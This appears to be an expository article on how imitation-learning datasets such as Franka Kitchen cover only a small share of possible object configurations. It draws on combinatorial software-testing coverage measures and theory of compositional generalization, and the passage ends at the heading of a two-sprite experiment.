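# Demonstration Data and Unseen Combinations of Objects: Limited Coverage and the Robustness of Learned Policies

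## Learning to act from recordings of scenes with many objects

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a robot or program learns a task from recordings of somebody doing it. One standard test setting is Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, an oven with four burners, a kettle, a microwave, an overhead light, two hinged cabinets and a cabinet with a sliding door. *Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced it along with recordings made by people steering the simulated arm in virtual reality. Each recording contains four household jobs in a row, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, switching on the light and sliding the cabinet open.

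All the recordings begin with the same scene. According to the documentation for Farama's *Franka Kitchen*, the current version of the environment, the doors start closed, the burners and the light start off, and the kettle stands on the bottom left burner. The people controlling the robot also did the tasks in only a few different orders. If somebody left the sliding cabinet open before the robot started and the robot's task was to open the microwave, a person would ignore the cabinet because it is irrelevant to that task. But no recording shows the cabinet open and everything else untouched, so the recordings do not determine what the trained arm will do there.

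### States, actions, policies and goals

A *state*, written s, is a description of the scene at one moment. In the kitchen, it is a list of joint angles and object positions. An *action* a is a command to the robot, here nine joint velocities, seven for the arm and two for the fingers of its gripper. When the robot takes action a in state s, the scene changes to a next state s′, and the triple (s, a, s′) is a *transition*. The physics of the scene determines the probability of each next state, written P(s′ | s, a). The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, adds a reward function r(s, a) that scores each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

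A *policy* π is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. Since one kitchen allows many tasks, the policy usually also takes as input a *goal* g, which describes how the scene should look at the end. The policy is then written π(a | s, g). In the kitchen, the robot earns a reward of one point for each job it completes, and a job is complete once the item is within a distance of 0.3 of its goal values.

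A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T of a person or a program doing a task. A *fixed dataset* D is a set of recordings that the learner cannot add to by acting in the environment. This restriction comes from settings where, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible.

### Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning

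*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrated action in each recorded state, by adjusting its parameters to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over all pairs (s, a) in D. This is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), presents it as a regression problem. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to one preferred action, maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the preferred action and the recorded one.

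Squared distance has a known weakness. If half the demonstrators grasp a kettle from the left and half from the right, the best prediction under that measure is the average of the two movements, which may miss the kettle. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), current systems address this by sampling from a learned distribution over actions, often generating a short sequence of them at a time. These systems are still trained to reproduce what the recordings contain. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on behaviour cloning and imitation learning.

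Recordings rarely come with a label for what the person was trying to achieve, so a goal-conditioned policy needs its goals from somewhere else. The common method is to treat a later state of the same recording as the goal of the earlier actions. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) defines goal-conditioned behaviour cloning this way. For the lower level of a two-level policy, Gupta and colleagues count every state that a recording reaches within the next 30 steps as a goal for which the current action was right. This method takes little effort and multiplies the training examples, but the policy never trains on a starting point from one recording and a goal from another.

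*Offline reinforcement learning* needs rewards as well as transitions, and seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], using D alone. A typical method trains a function Q(s, a) on the recorded transitions to estimate the reward still to come after action a in state s, then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Because the method evaluates actions by their consequences, it can in principle do better than the people or programs that made the recordings. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmark datasets for this kind of learning, describes one way this can happen, called *stitching*. A learner given one recording that runs from A to B and another from B to C can combine them to travel from A to C.

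Estimates of Q can be badly wrong for actions that do not appear in the dataset, so many methods add some protection. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated value of those actions. The open cabinet is a different problem, because the robot's action may be familiar while the scene around it is not. Stitching does not obviously help either, because it needs a state B that both recordings pass through. *Physical AI* states that none of these methods "creates evidence for outcomes absent from the data."

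### A scene as a combination of entities

So far a state has been one long list of numbers. To say what is new about the kitchen with the open cabinet, one has to divide the list into parts. An *entity* is a separately described part of the scene, such as the arm, the kettle or another car on the road. If there are N of them and Sᵢ is the set of states that entity i can be in, then the set of all states is the product

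S = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_N.

A *configuration* is one element of this product, (s₁, s₂, …, s_N), the states of all entities at one moment. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the division into entities is known in advance and does not change. This assumption is easily met in a simulator, because the programmer has already given each object its own variables. With camera images, a person or a program must first identify the entities. The product contains every combination of entity states, including some that are physically impossible, such as two solid objects in the same place.

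In the version of the kitchen that Armengol Urpí and colleagues use, the policy receives 51 numbers at each step. Nine describe the robot, 21 the kitchen items, and 21 the goal. Farama's list of variables gives the meaning of the item numbers:

| Part of the observation | Numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 9 | seven arm joints, two gripper fingers |
| Four burners | 8 | for each, the angle of the knob and the position of the burner joint |
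| Overhead light | 2 | the switch and the light joint |
| Sliding cabinet | 1 | how far the door has slid |
| Two hinged cabinets | 2 | the angle of each door |
| Microwave | 1 | the angle of the door |
| Kettle | 7 | three for position, four for orientation |
| Goal | 21 | a desired value for each of the 21 item numbers |

There are eleven entities, including the robot, counting each burner and each cabinet separately. The goal is provided with the state as an instruction, not as an entity. Other versions of the environment arrange the numbers differently (some add velocities, some pad the goal to 30 numbers), but the items and their order stay the same.

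One of the 51 numbers in the list is for the sliding cabinet, and a policy receives it as an input like any other. Nothing in the format marks it as irrelevant to the microwave, so the policy has to learn this from the recordings alone.

### Distribution, support and what lies outside

Take two entities only, the microwave door and the sliding cabinet, and divide the travel of each into three positions. Suppose that in every recording a person opens the microwave first and the cabinet second. The table gives invented shares of the recorded moments for each of the nine configurations:

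| | Cabinet closed | Cabinet half open | Cabinet open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microwave closed** | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| **Microwave half open** | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Microwave open** | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The nine percentages form a *distribution*, which gives the probability of each configuration. The *support* of the distribution is the set of configurations with a probability above zero, here the five cells along the left side and the bottom of the grid. The other four cells are *out of distribution*. The top right cell, a kitchen with an open cabinet and a closed microwave, is out of distribution even though no row or column of the grid is empty. Each door appears somewhere in each of its positions, so a learner that examined the two doors one at a time would find nothing missing.

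Armengol Urpí and colleagues motivate their work with the same pair of objects. With all eleven entities, the grid has eleven axes instead of two, and the recordings cover a far smaller share of it.

Real positions are continuous, so a door angle in use will almost never exactly equal a recorded one, and a strict comparison with the recordings would make every state new. Support is therefore the region of states that the recording process could have generated, and the dataset is a finite sample from that process. For continuous quantities, a state is in the support if its probability density is above zero. In practice, one checks whether the state is close to recorded ones. There is no general rule for how close is close enough, but a cabinet that is fully open in use and was always shut at that point in the recordings is clearly too far from them.

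A robot can end up outside the support of the data in two ways. First, its own choices may take it there, as when a slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next movement is worse. Much of the literature is about this problem. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify the key challenge of the field as the shift that arises from differences between the learned policy and the policy that produced the data, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns of visits to states for which the dataset holds no information. Second, somebody may arrange the scene differently. The robot is then out of distribution at the first step, before the policy has made any choice, even if the policy imitates the recorded movements perfectly.

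### What the kitchen recordings contain

Most later work uses Fu and colleagues' version of the kitchen recordings, which consists of three datasets with four target tasks each. In "complete", every recording shows all four targets in order: microwave, kettle, light switch and sliding cabinet. The "partial" and "mixed" datasets draw on a larger pool of recordings in which people also did unrelated tasks. A few recordings in "partial" still show all four targets. In "mixed", the bottom burner replaces the sliding cabinet as a target, and no recording shows all four, so the learner must combine parts of different recordings. Fu and colleagues note that joining recorded parts is not enough here, because the recordings follow complicated paths through a large state space, and that an algorithm must also generalise to states it has not seen.

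The number of recordings varies with the version, but the differences matter little. In the current releases, Farama's *Complete* has 19 recordings with 4,209 steps, while Farama's *Partial* and Farama's *Mixed* each have 621 recordings with 156,560 steps. *DIA* (2026), working with an older release, counts 17 recordings in "complete" and roughly 550 in the shared pool, of which 17 finish all four targets of "partial" and 215 finish three. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (2021) counts 603 recordings in the original collection.

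The similarity of the recordings matters more for unseen combinations. Each recording contains four of seven possible jobs, which would allow 840 different orders. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) works with 25 distinct sequences in its version of the data, and *CEIP* (2022) counts 33. Some sequences are common and others very rare. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* tabulated which job follows which and found that a person's first three jobs make the fourth almost certain. In the merged data of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 60% of the recordings begin with the microwave, 30% with the kettle and 10% with the bottom burner. None begins with the sliding cabinet, the light or the hinged cabinet.

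The starting scene adds no variety. *DIA* documents that every reset returns the arm and all objects to one fixed configuration, and that episodes differ at the start only through sensor noise of at most 0.01 on each position. The sliding cabinet counts as fully open at 0.37, so this noise is too small to make a closed cabinet look open.

The cabinet starts closed and is never the first thing to move, so the scene from the beginning of this section, with the cabinet open and everything else untouched, lies outside the support. The pair "cabinet open, microwave closed" lies inside it, because one of the recorded sequences in *CEIP* moves the kettle, turns on two burners and then slides the cabinet open, with no microwave task. But by the time the cabinet opens in that recording, the kettle and the burners have changed as well. Whether a combination counts as seen therefore depends on how many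 entities are considered together, and a policy that takes all 51 numbers as input receives the state of all of them.

### Why this is a question of robustness

A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those of its training. Here the difference can be as small as a cupboard left open. A policy is a function on the whole of S, so it returns nine joint velocities within the permitted range for every configuration, whether thousands of recorded moments resemble that configuration or none do. The training objective does not train the policy to warn of unfamiliar configurations, so people who want a warning generally have to build it themselves. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a separate detector that reads the policy's inputs and outputs and estimates, while the robot is moving, whether the situation is unfamiliar.

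## How many arrangements a scene has and how few a dataset holds

If each of N entities can be in any of v states, the scene has vᴺ configurations. Each added entity multiplies that total by v, but a new demonstration adds only one recording to the dataset. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) gives this growth as one reason reinforcement learning is difficult in scenes with many objects. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about robot data. Object poses, camera positions, clutter and materials "multiply rather than add", so covering one of them does not cover its combinations with the others.

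The kitchen has ten items besides the arm. If each item has only two states, such as on or off, open or closed, or moved or not moved, the scene has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. With ten positions per item, it has ten billion.

### Six objects and 1,000 demonstrations

In a smaller scene, six different objects stand on a table, and each has ten possible places of its own that no other object can block, which gives 10⁶, or one million, layouts. Somebody records 1,000 demonstrations and, before each one, draws a place for every object independently at random. The starting layouts in this dataset cover at most 1,000 of the million, or 0.1%. At a minute per demonstration, the recording takes about 17 hours. Covering 99% of the layouts this way would take about 4.6 million demonstrations, or almost nine years of recording day and night.

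Smaller groups of objects fare much better. Pick t of the six objects and one place for each, for example the cup at place 3 and the plate at place 7 (t = 2). A random layout matches this choice with probability 10⁻ᵗ and misses it with probability 1 − 10⁻ᵗ. Since the draws are independent, all 1,000 layouts miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻ᵗ)¹⁰⁰⁰. The expected share of such combinations that appear somewhere in the dataset is therefore

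1 − (1 − 10⁻ᵗ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Objects taken together (t) | Possible combinations | Expected share seen | Average appearances of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 99.996% | 10 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 600,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

The second column is the number of ways to choose t objects out of six, times 10ᵗ. For pairs, this is 15 × 100.

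A new random layout of the six objects is almost certainly missing from the dataset, but all 15 of its pairs have very probably appeared before. On average, about seven of its 20 triples and 13 or 14 of its 15 quadruples are new. The formula does not include the number of objects in the scene, so adding a seventh would leave the expected share of pairs seen at 99.996%, though it would cut the share of complete layouts seen to 0.01%.

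### Coverage in software testing

Software testers met this problem earlier, because a program with many settings has too many combinations to try. They measure a set of tests by its *t-way coverage*, the share of possible t-way combinations it contains. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|, where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The third column of the table gives the expected t-way coverage of the 1,000 layouts.

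The formula agrees well with practice. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) generated 172 random tests for a system with ten settings of ten values each. The tests covered 82.21% of all pairs, and the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁷², or 82.25%.

Testers need not choose at random, however. A *covering array* is a list of tests that includes, for any t settings, every combination of their values at least once. One array in the guide covers every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings in 13 tests, whereas testing all complete combinations would take 1,024. Finding the shortest array is computationally hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, but practical programs find reasonably short ones. For ten settings with ten values each, the program Kuhn and colleagues used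 covers all pairs of values in 172 tests. For 25 such settings it takes 229 tests, although the number of complete combinations rises from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁵.

The list grows slowly because its length is roughly proportional to vᵗ log N, where N is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of settings in a combination. There are C(N, t) ways to choose t settings, so m random tests miss C(N, t) · vᵗ · (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᵐ combinations on average. Once m reaches about vᵗ · ln(C(N, t) · vᵗ), this average falls below one, so some list of that length must cover every combination. N appears in this bound only inside the logarithm. For pairs of the six objects on the table, the bound is about 730 layouts, and a planned list can be much shorter.

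Raising t, by contrast, greatly increases the number of tests. With ten settings of ten values each, the arrays in the guide grow from 172 tests for pairs to 2,367 for triples and 29,231 for quadruples.

Testers accept a small t because software failures usually depend on only a few variables. In one NASA application, 67% of the failures were triggered by the value of a single variable, 93% by combinations of at most two, and 98% by combinations of at most three. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, reports that no failure in the collected data involved more than six variables. This is an empirical rule about programs written by people, in which a faulty line typically runs only when a condition on two or three variables is met. A learned policy computes its action from all of its inputs at every step, so there is no similar reason to expect that covering pairs or triples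 will be enough.

### Measuring the coverage of training data

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech have applied these measures to machine learning. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to compare two datasets by computing the share of t-way combinations in the data a model will be used on that are missing from its training data. If a model were trained on the 1,000 recorded layouts and used on a new batch of random ones, this share would be close to zero for pairs, about 37% for triples and about 90% for quadruples.

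Kuhn describes a case in which models had to tell whether a satellite image contained an aircraft. One set held 21,151 images of Southern California and the other 10,849 of Northern California. The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges. The larger set lacked 12% of the pairs of feature ranges found in the smaller one, while the smaller set lacked only 2% of those in the larger. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. This result fits the difference in coverage rather than the difference in size, though two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

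Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They used four coarse features to identify individual test images that contained a pair of values absent from the training data. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network was right on 76% of the images with only familiar pairs and 51% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. They present this as an answer to critics who had found no relation between coverage and error, but in their own first experiments the relation disappeared when they left out the feature that responded to rotation. Coverage is therefore informative only if the chosen features matter to the model, and even on fully covered images, the network's 49% accuracy at 45 degrees was poor.

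A single test that triggers a software fault is enough to find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so a combination that appears only once may not change its behaviour. In their pilot study, adding data did not always undo the effects of an uneven distribution. The 63% coverage of triples in the worked example is therefore less useful than it appears, because more than half of the covered triples appear only once.

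### Why real recordings vary less than random layouts

The 1,000 random layouts are a favourable case, partly because successive moments of a recording are nearly identical. If each demonstration lasts 200 steps, the dataset holds 200,000 states, which could in principle show a fifth of all layouts. But a demonstration that carries one object from one place to another leaves the other five where they were. Ignoring the moments in transit, each demonstration shows two layouts, so the whole dataset shows at most 2,000. Ten of the 15 pairs in the second layout also appear in the first.

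People also do things in a habitual order. If we track only whether each of the six objects has been moved, there are 2⁶ = 64 configurations. If every demonstrator moves all six in the same order, the recordings contain only seven of these, from none moved to all moved, however many recordings there are. For any two objects, three of the four combinations occur, but the later object is never moved while the earlier one is untouched, as in the grid for the microwave and the cabinet.

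The actual kitchen recordings show the jobs done in several orders, but they still miss many configurations. Seven jobs, each done or not done, give 128 configurations. Every recording starts with none done and contains four jobs, so the 29 configurations with five or more jobs done cannot appear. Of the seven configurations with exactly one job done, the merged data of Armengol Urpí and colleagues include only three, because only three of the jobs ever come first in a recording.

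Coverage also depends on how people reset the scene. Suppose the collector returns all six objects to their usual places and moves just one of them before each demonstration. With ten possible places per object, this allows only 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 starting layouts, which 1,000 demonstrations can only repeat. Testers call this pattern *base-choice testing*. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, derives its coverage as (1 + t(v − 1)) / vᵗ for combinations of t objects with v places each. Here, it covers 19% of pairs and 2.8% of triples, while 1,000 random layouts would cover nearly all pairs and 63% of triples.

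A dataset can look perfectly balanced and still do worse. Suppose the first layout has all six objects at their first place, the second has them all at their second, and so on up to the tenth. Each object appears equally often at each of its places, yet the ten layouts contain only 10% of the pairs. *Tev* (2026), which describes a large collection of training environments for AI agents, uses the term *template locking* for data in which the values of each property are balanced but appear only in a few fixed combinations. To guard against this, the collection's makers label every environment on 19 properties and add environments until every valid pair of values has appeared.

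The frequency of such patterns in robot data is less well documented. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that real demonstrations tend to use a small set of fixed layouts, that the order of actions follows the collectors' daily habits, and that people record in convenient settings. They offer this as background and do not measure it.

Hand-designed software tests can cover fewer combinations than random ones would. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, examined 7,489 tests that engineers had designed for a spacecraft program with 82 variables, most of them on/off. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. If the variables can be set freely, the same number of random tests would almost certainly have included every combination for all the pairs. The engineers were checking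 normal operation and known fault scenarios, so they had no reason to spread their tests evenly, and a person demonstrating household jobs has no reason to spread demonstrations evenly either.

### How much of the full count matters

The count used so far, vᴺ, may be too high, because many of the configurations it includes could be impossible, equivalent to one another or irrelevant to the task. The table shows the worked example adjusted for this, still with 1,000 random demonstrations.

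| Scene | Layouts that count | Expected share seen |
|---|---|---|
| Six different objects, each with its own ten places | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Six different objects sharing ten places, one object per place | 151,200 | 0.7% |
| Three identical cups and three identical plates sharing ten places | 4,200 | 21% |
| Six identical cups sharing ten places | 210 | 99% |
| Original scene, only three objects matter | 1,000 | 63% |
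| Original scene, only two objects matter | 100 | nearly 100% |

Excluding impossible layouts makes the least difference here. If the objects share one set of ten places and no two fit in the same place, 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200 layouts remain, about 15% of the original number. Testers already exclude invalid combinations when they compute coverage, and some robotics researchers do something similar when they choose starting positions. *Mulligan* (2026) rejects placements in which a nut and a peg would collide. The correction is larger in more crowded scenes, but it is probably small in the kitchen, where almost every item turns or slides in its own place.

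Interchangeable objects can remove the gap. Six identical cups can swap places in 6! = 720 ways without changing the scene in any way that matters. With ten places, that leaves 210 arrangements, and the number never exceeds 252 however many cups there are, so it no longer grows exponentially. But this only helps a policy that treats the cups alike. If the input is a fixed list with the first cup's coordinates, then the second's, and so on, each arrangement corresponds to 720 different inputs, and the policy has to learn from the recordings that they are equivalent. Few scenes consist of six identical objects, and hardly any of the kitchen items are interchangeable, because they have different functions and fixed locations.

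The most serious objection is that most jobs involve few objects, so the rest are irrelevant. If the right action depends on only t of the six objects, only 10ᵗ arrangements matter, and the expected share seen is the t-way coverage from the first table. A thousand random demonstrations would be ample for a task that involves two objects. But somebody or something has to know which two, and recordings like those of the kitchen may not reveal it. The relevant objects also change with the goal, and sometimes with the layout, as when a bottle stands in the arm's path. Pitis and colleagues give the example of pool balls that are far apart and do not affect one another now. A good player still has to consider all of them, because they may collide later.

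Even v is partly a matter of choice, since real positions are continuous. If each of the six objects has three broad zones instead of ten positions, there are 729 possible layouts, and 1,000 random demonstrations would show about 75% of them. With twenty positions per object, there are 64 million layouts. The right division depends on how far an object can move before the robot has to act differently. That distance may be a few millimetres for the cup the robot is about to grasp and half a metre for a plate at the far end of the table.

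*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sufficient dataset can contain far fewer than all the possible combinations. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. The researchers trained a policy on 16 of them, chosen so that every pair of choices appeared exactly once. It succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48 tasks, while a policy trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% overall. Covering every pair was essential to this result, since training on only four tasks, in which each object, container and button appeared once, gave a success rate of 0.83% on the unseen tasks.

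The result is evidence that a robot does not need vᴺ demonstrations, but the conditions were favourable. The three choices were independent of one another, so at any moment the robot's next movement depended mainly on one of them, and the training set was planned. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may require covering groups larger than pairs, though still far fewer tasks than the full product.

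## Seen parts and unseen combinations

Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded on most of 48 tasks that were missing from its training data, so a policy can sometimes handle combinations it has not seen. Whether a learner can work out the right response to a new combination depends on which combinations the data contain and how the parts combine. Most theory on this question concerns images, and only some of it applies to robot actions.

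### Three kinds of shift

The grid for the microwave and the sliding cabinet can show three ways a test may differ from the training data if it has an extra column for a cabinet whose door has come off. No recording contains such a cabinet.

| | Cabinet closed | Cabinet half open | Cabinet open | Cabinet door missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microwave closed** | seen, 30% | unseen combination | unseen combination | unseen part |
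| **Microwave half open** | seen, 10% | unseen combination | unseen combination | unseen part |
| **Microwave open** | seen, 30% | seen, 10% | seen, 20% | unseen part |

In a *frequency shift*, the test cases come from the same five seen cells but in different proportions. For example, both doors might be open 50% of the time in the test but 20% in training. A standard remedy is to weight each training example by its test probability divided by its training probability, which is 50/20 = 2.5 for examples with both doors open. This does not help with an empty cell, because it has no examples to weight.

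An *unseen combination* is a test case in one of the four empty cells among the first three columns. Duan, He and colleagues (2025) call such states *out-of-combination* in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*. Every element of the configuration occurred somewhere in training, but the configuration lies outside the training support.

A test with an *unseen part* belongs in the last column. Duan and colleagues consider this problem ill-posed without further assumptions, such as a measure of distance between states. Some unseen parts are easier to handle than a missing door. If the recordings had shown the cabinet only closed and fully open, a half-open cabinet would require the policy to interpolate between known positions, which is a different skill from recombining known parts.

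Definitions also differ on whether a test of unseen combinations may include seen ones. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) requires only that some test combinations be new, while *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires that training and test share none. A policy that succeeds on every seen combination and fails on every unseen one would score 56% on a test that draws the nine cells of the original grid equally often, but 0% on a test of only the unseen cells.

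### Two definitions of seen parts

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, define the condition that every part has been seen. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution, and let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the distributions of entity i's state alone, whatever the other entities are doing. P has *compositional support* with respect to Q if

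supp Pᵢ = supp Qᵢ for every entity i.

The marginal supports must therefore match, but the joint supports may differ. In the kitchen grid, each door occurs in all three of its positions, so the training data have compositional support for a test on all nine original cells. They do not have it for a test that includes the missing door.

Duan and colleagues' formula is looser. It pools the elements over all places in the scene and requires only that

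⋃ᵢ supp Qᵢ ⊆ ⋃ᵢ supp Pᵢ.

A road scene with two vehicles, one ahead of the robot car and one behind it, separates the two conditions.

| | Vehicle ahead | Vehicle behind | Pooled elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | always a car | always a bicycle | car, bicycle |
| Test | always a bicycle | always a car | car, bicycle |

The pooled sets are equal, so the scene satisfies Duan and colleagues' formula. It does not meet Wiedemer and colleagues' definition, because no training scene has a bicycle ahead. Duan and colleagues explain their formula as requiring full marginal support, the stricter condition.

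Pooling makes sense if the learner processes every vehicle with the same network, because it can then learn from bicycles behind the car what a bicycle looks like anywhere. Even then, it has no examples of braking for a bicycle. If the input is a fixed list, the weights for "vehicle ahead" have never been trained on a bicycle. In the kitchen, pooling would be meaningless because a door angle and the height of a kettle are not interchangeable.

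Both definitions also depend on what counts as a part. Duan and colleagues treat the type of vehicle as the part, and its colour and speed as attributes that do not count towards the combination. By that standard, a bicycle at an unfamiliar speed beside a familiar car is not a new combination.

### Four aligned cubes

Training data can include every position of each object but almost none of the possible combinations of those positions. Armengol Urpí and colleagues built such a case with a simulated robot arm and four cubes. At the start of each training episode, all four cubes share one x-position, drawn from five options. At test time, each cube's x-position is drawn independently from the same five.

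| Cubes taken together | Possible x-positions | Present in training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 | 5 | 4% |
| 4 | 625 | 5 | 0.8% |

Every cube appears in every position in the training data, yet 99.2% of the test layouts are new. More episodes of the same kind would not help, since the dataset already has 40,000, or about 8,000 for each aligned layout. If the cubes' positions had been drawn independently, that many episodes would almost certainly have included all 625 layouts many times over. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) proves more generally that if a training set is a random selection of a fixed share of all combinations, and there are enough combinations in total, it very probably contains every value of every factor and every combination of any fixed number of factors.

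The 0.8% figure describes starting layouts. Once the arm moves a cube, the cubes may no longer be aligned, so the full recordings contain some other arrangements. But these arrangements come from the arm's own movements and are not an even sample of the 625.

The aligned layouts also violate an assumption made in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), which is that each training combination has a neighbour in the training set that differs from it in just one attribute. Any two aligned layouts differ in all four cubes, so comparing them never isolates the effect of moving one cube. The five seen cells of the kitchen grid do satisfy the assumption. For example, two of them differ only in whether the microwave is open.

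### When the seen cells determine the others

Such comparisons can fill an empty cell if the parts combine in a simple way. Suppose a quantity f depends on the microwave's position m and the cabinet's position c as a sum, f(m, c) = a(m) + b(c). Then

f(closed, open) = f(closed, closed) + f(open, open) − f(open, closed).

All three terms on the right come from seen cells, and the same arithmetic works for the other three empty cells. The five seen cells therefore determine all nine, if the sum is the right form.

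Mahajan and colleagues apply this to image recognition. Their example has two types of bird and two backgrounds, with no training photographs of waterbirds on land. They assume that each attribute adds its own term to the logarithm of an image's probability, apart from a normalising constant. The missing group can then be derived as landbirds on land, minus landbirds on water, plus waterbirds on water. Each configuration can be written as a string of zeros and ones, with a single one marking the value of each attribute. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reach a new configuration if and only if its string is a weighted sum of seen strings, with weights that add up to 1. They call the set of reachable configurations the *discrete affine hull*.

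For the aligned cubes, this set contains only the five training layouts. To put the first cube at position 1, the weighted sum must put all its weight on the layout with every cube at position 1, which fixes the other three cubes there too. Therefore, even a learner that correctly assumes a sum cannot infer any new layout from these data.

Seventeen well-chosen layouts would be enough for all 625. One can start from any layout and move each of the four cubes, on its own, to each of its four other positions, which gives 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 layouts. This is again base-choice testing, and it covers only 36% of the pairs of cube positions. The layouts are still enough because they isolate every individual effect and the effects add.

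The number of combinations that must be seen rises quickly if the parts interact. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) treats the grid as a partly filled matrix whose entries are sums of products, f₁(x)g₁(y) + f₂(x)g₂(y) + …. With one product, a full row and a full column still determine the rest, as long as the cell where they cross is not zero. With two products, two full rows and two full columns are generally needed, which is eight of the nine cells on a three-by-three grid.

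### A theorem for known ways of combining parts

Many combinations are not sums. When one object in a picture stands in front of another, it hides part of it. Wiedemer and colleagues cover such cases by writing the process that produces the output as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Here zₖ describes part k, the component function φₖ turns that description into an intermediate result, and the composition function C combines the results. In the running example, the parts are *sprites*, small coloured shapes on a black background. Each φₖ draws one sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. Under the theorem's premises, a learned model f̂ that matches f on the training distribution also matches it on every new combination of the same parts.

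The most important premise is that the composition function C is known. The model must use the same C as the real process, so it only has to learn the φₖ. If C could be anything, every function would fit the formula, because C could be the whole function and each φₖ could pass its input on unchanged. Wiedemer and colleagues consider a known C roughly realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language.

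With compositional support, the training data contain the examples needed to learn each φₖ. If a sprite never appears in some position during training, the model cannot learn from the data how to draw it there.

*Sufficient support* is a stronger requirement, because seeing a part is of little use if the rest of the scene hides it. The proof measures how the output changes when one part changes slightly, and uses the chain rule:

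∂f/∂zₖ = (∂C/∂φₖ) · (∂φₖ/∂zₖ).

The training data determine the left side if they contain small independent variations of each part, which formally means that their support must lie in an open set. Recovering the last factor requires inverting the factor before it, which is impossible for a hidden pixel because changing that pixel has no effect on the picture. For each setting of a sprite, the premise therefore requires a finite group of training images with that setting that together show every pixel at least once, though no single image has to show the whole sprite. Formally, the sum of ∂C/∂φₖ over the group must have full rank.

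The theorem also requires that C and the component functions be differentiable and that C not change arbitrarily fast, so that the slopes recovered in this way determine the functions up to a constant. It removes the constant by assuming that the true and learned component functions agree at one starting point. The theorem assumes a perfect fit on the training distribution and gives no bound on the error when the fit is imperfect.

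A thin diagonal support shows why compositional support alone is not enough. Suppose each sprite can appear anywhere, but the two are always in nearly the same place. Each sprite's marginal support is full, but the front sprite always covers part of the one behind, and the covered pixels never appear in the data. A wider diagonal lets the sprites move far enough apart to show those pixels. If the two images were added together, with nothing hidden, even a thin band would be enough, because one could measure each sprite's effect at every position. The aligned cubes have no band at all, because their x-positions never vary independently, so they violate sufficient support whatever C is.

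### The two-sprite experiment

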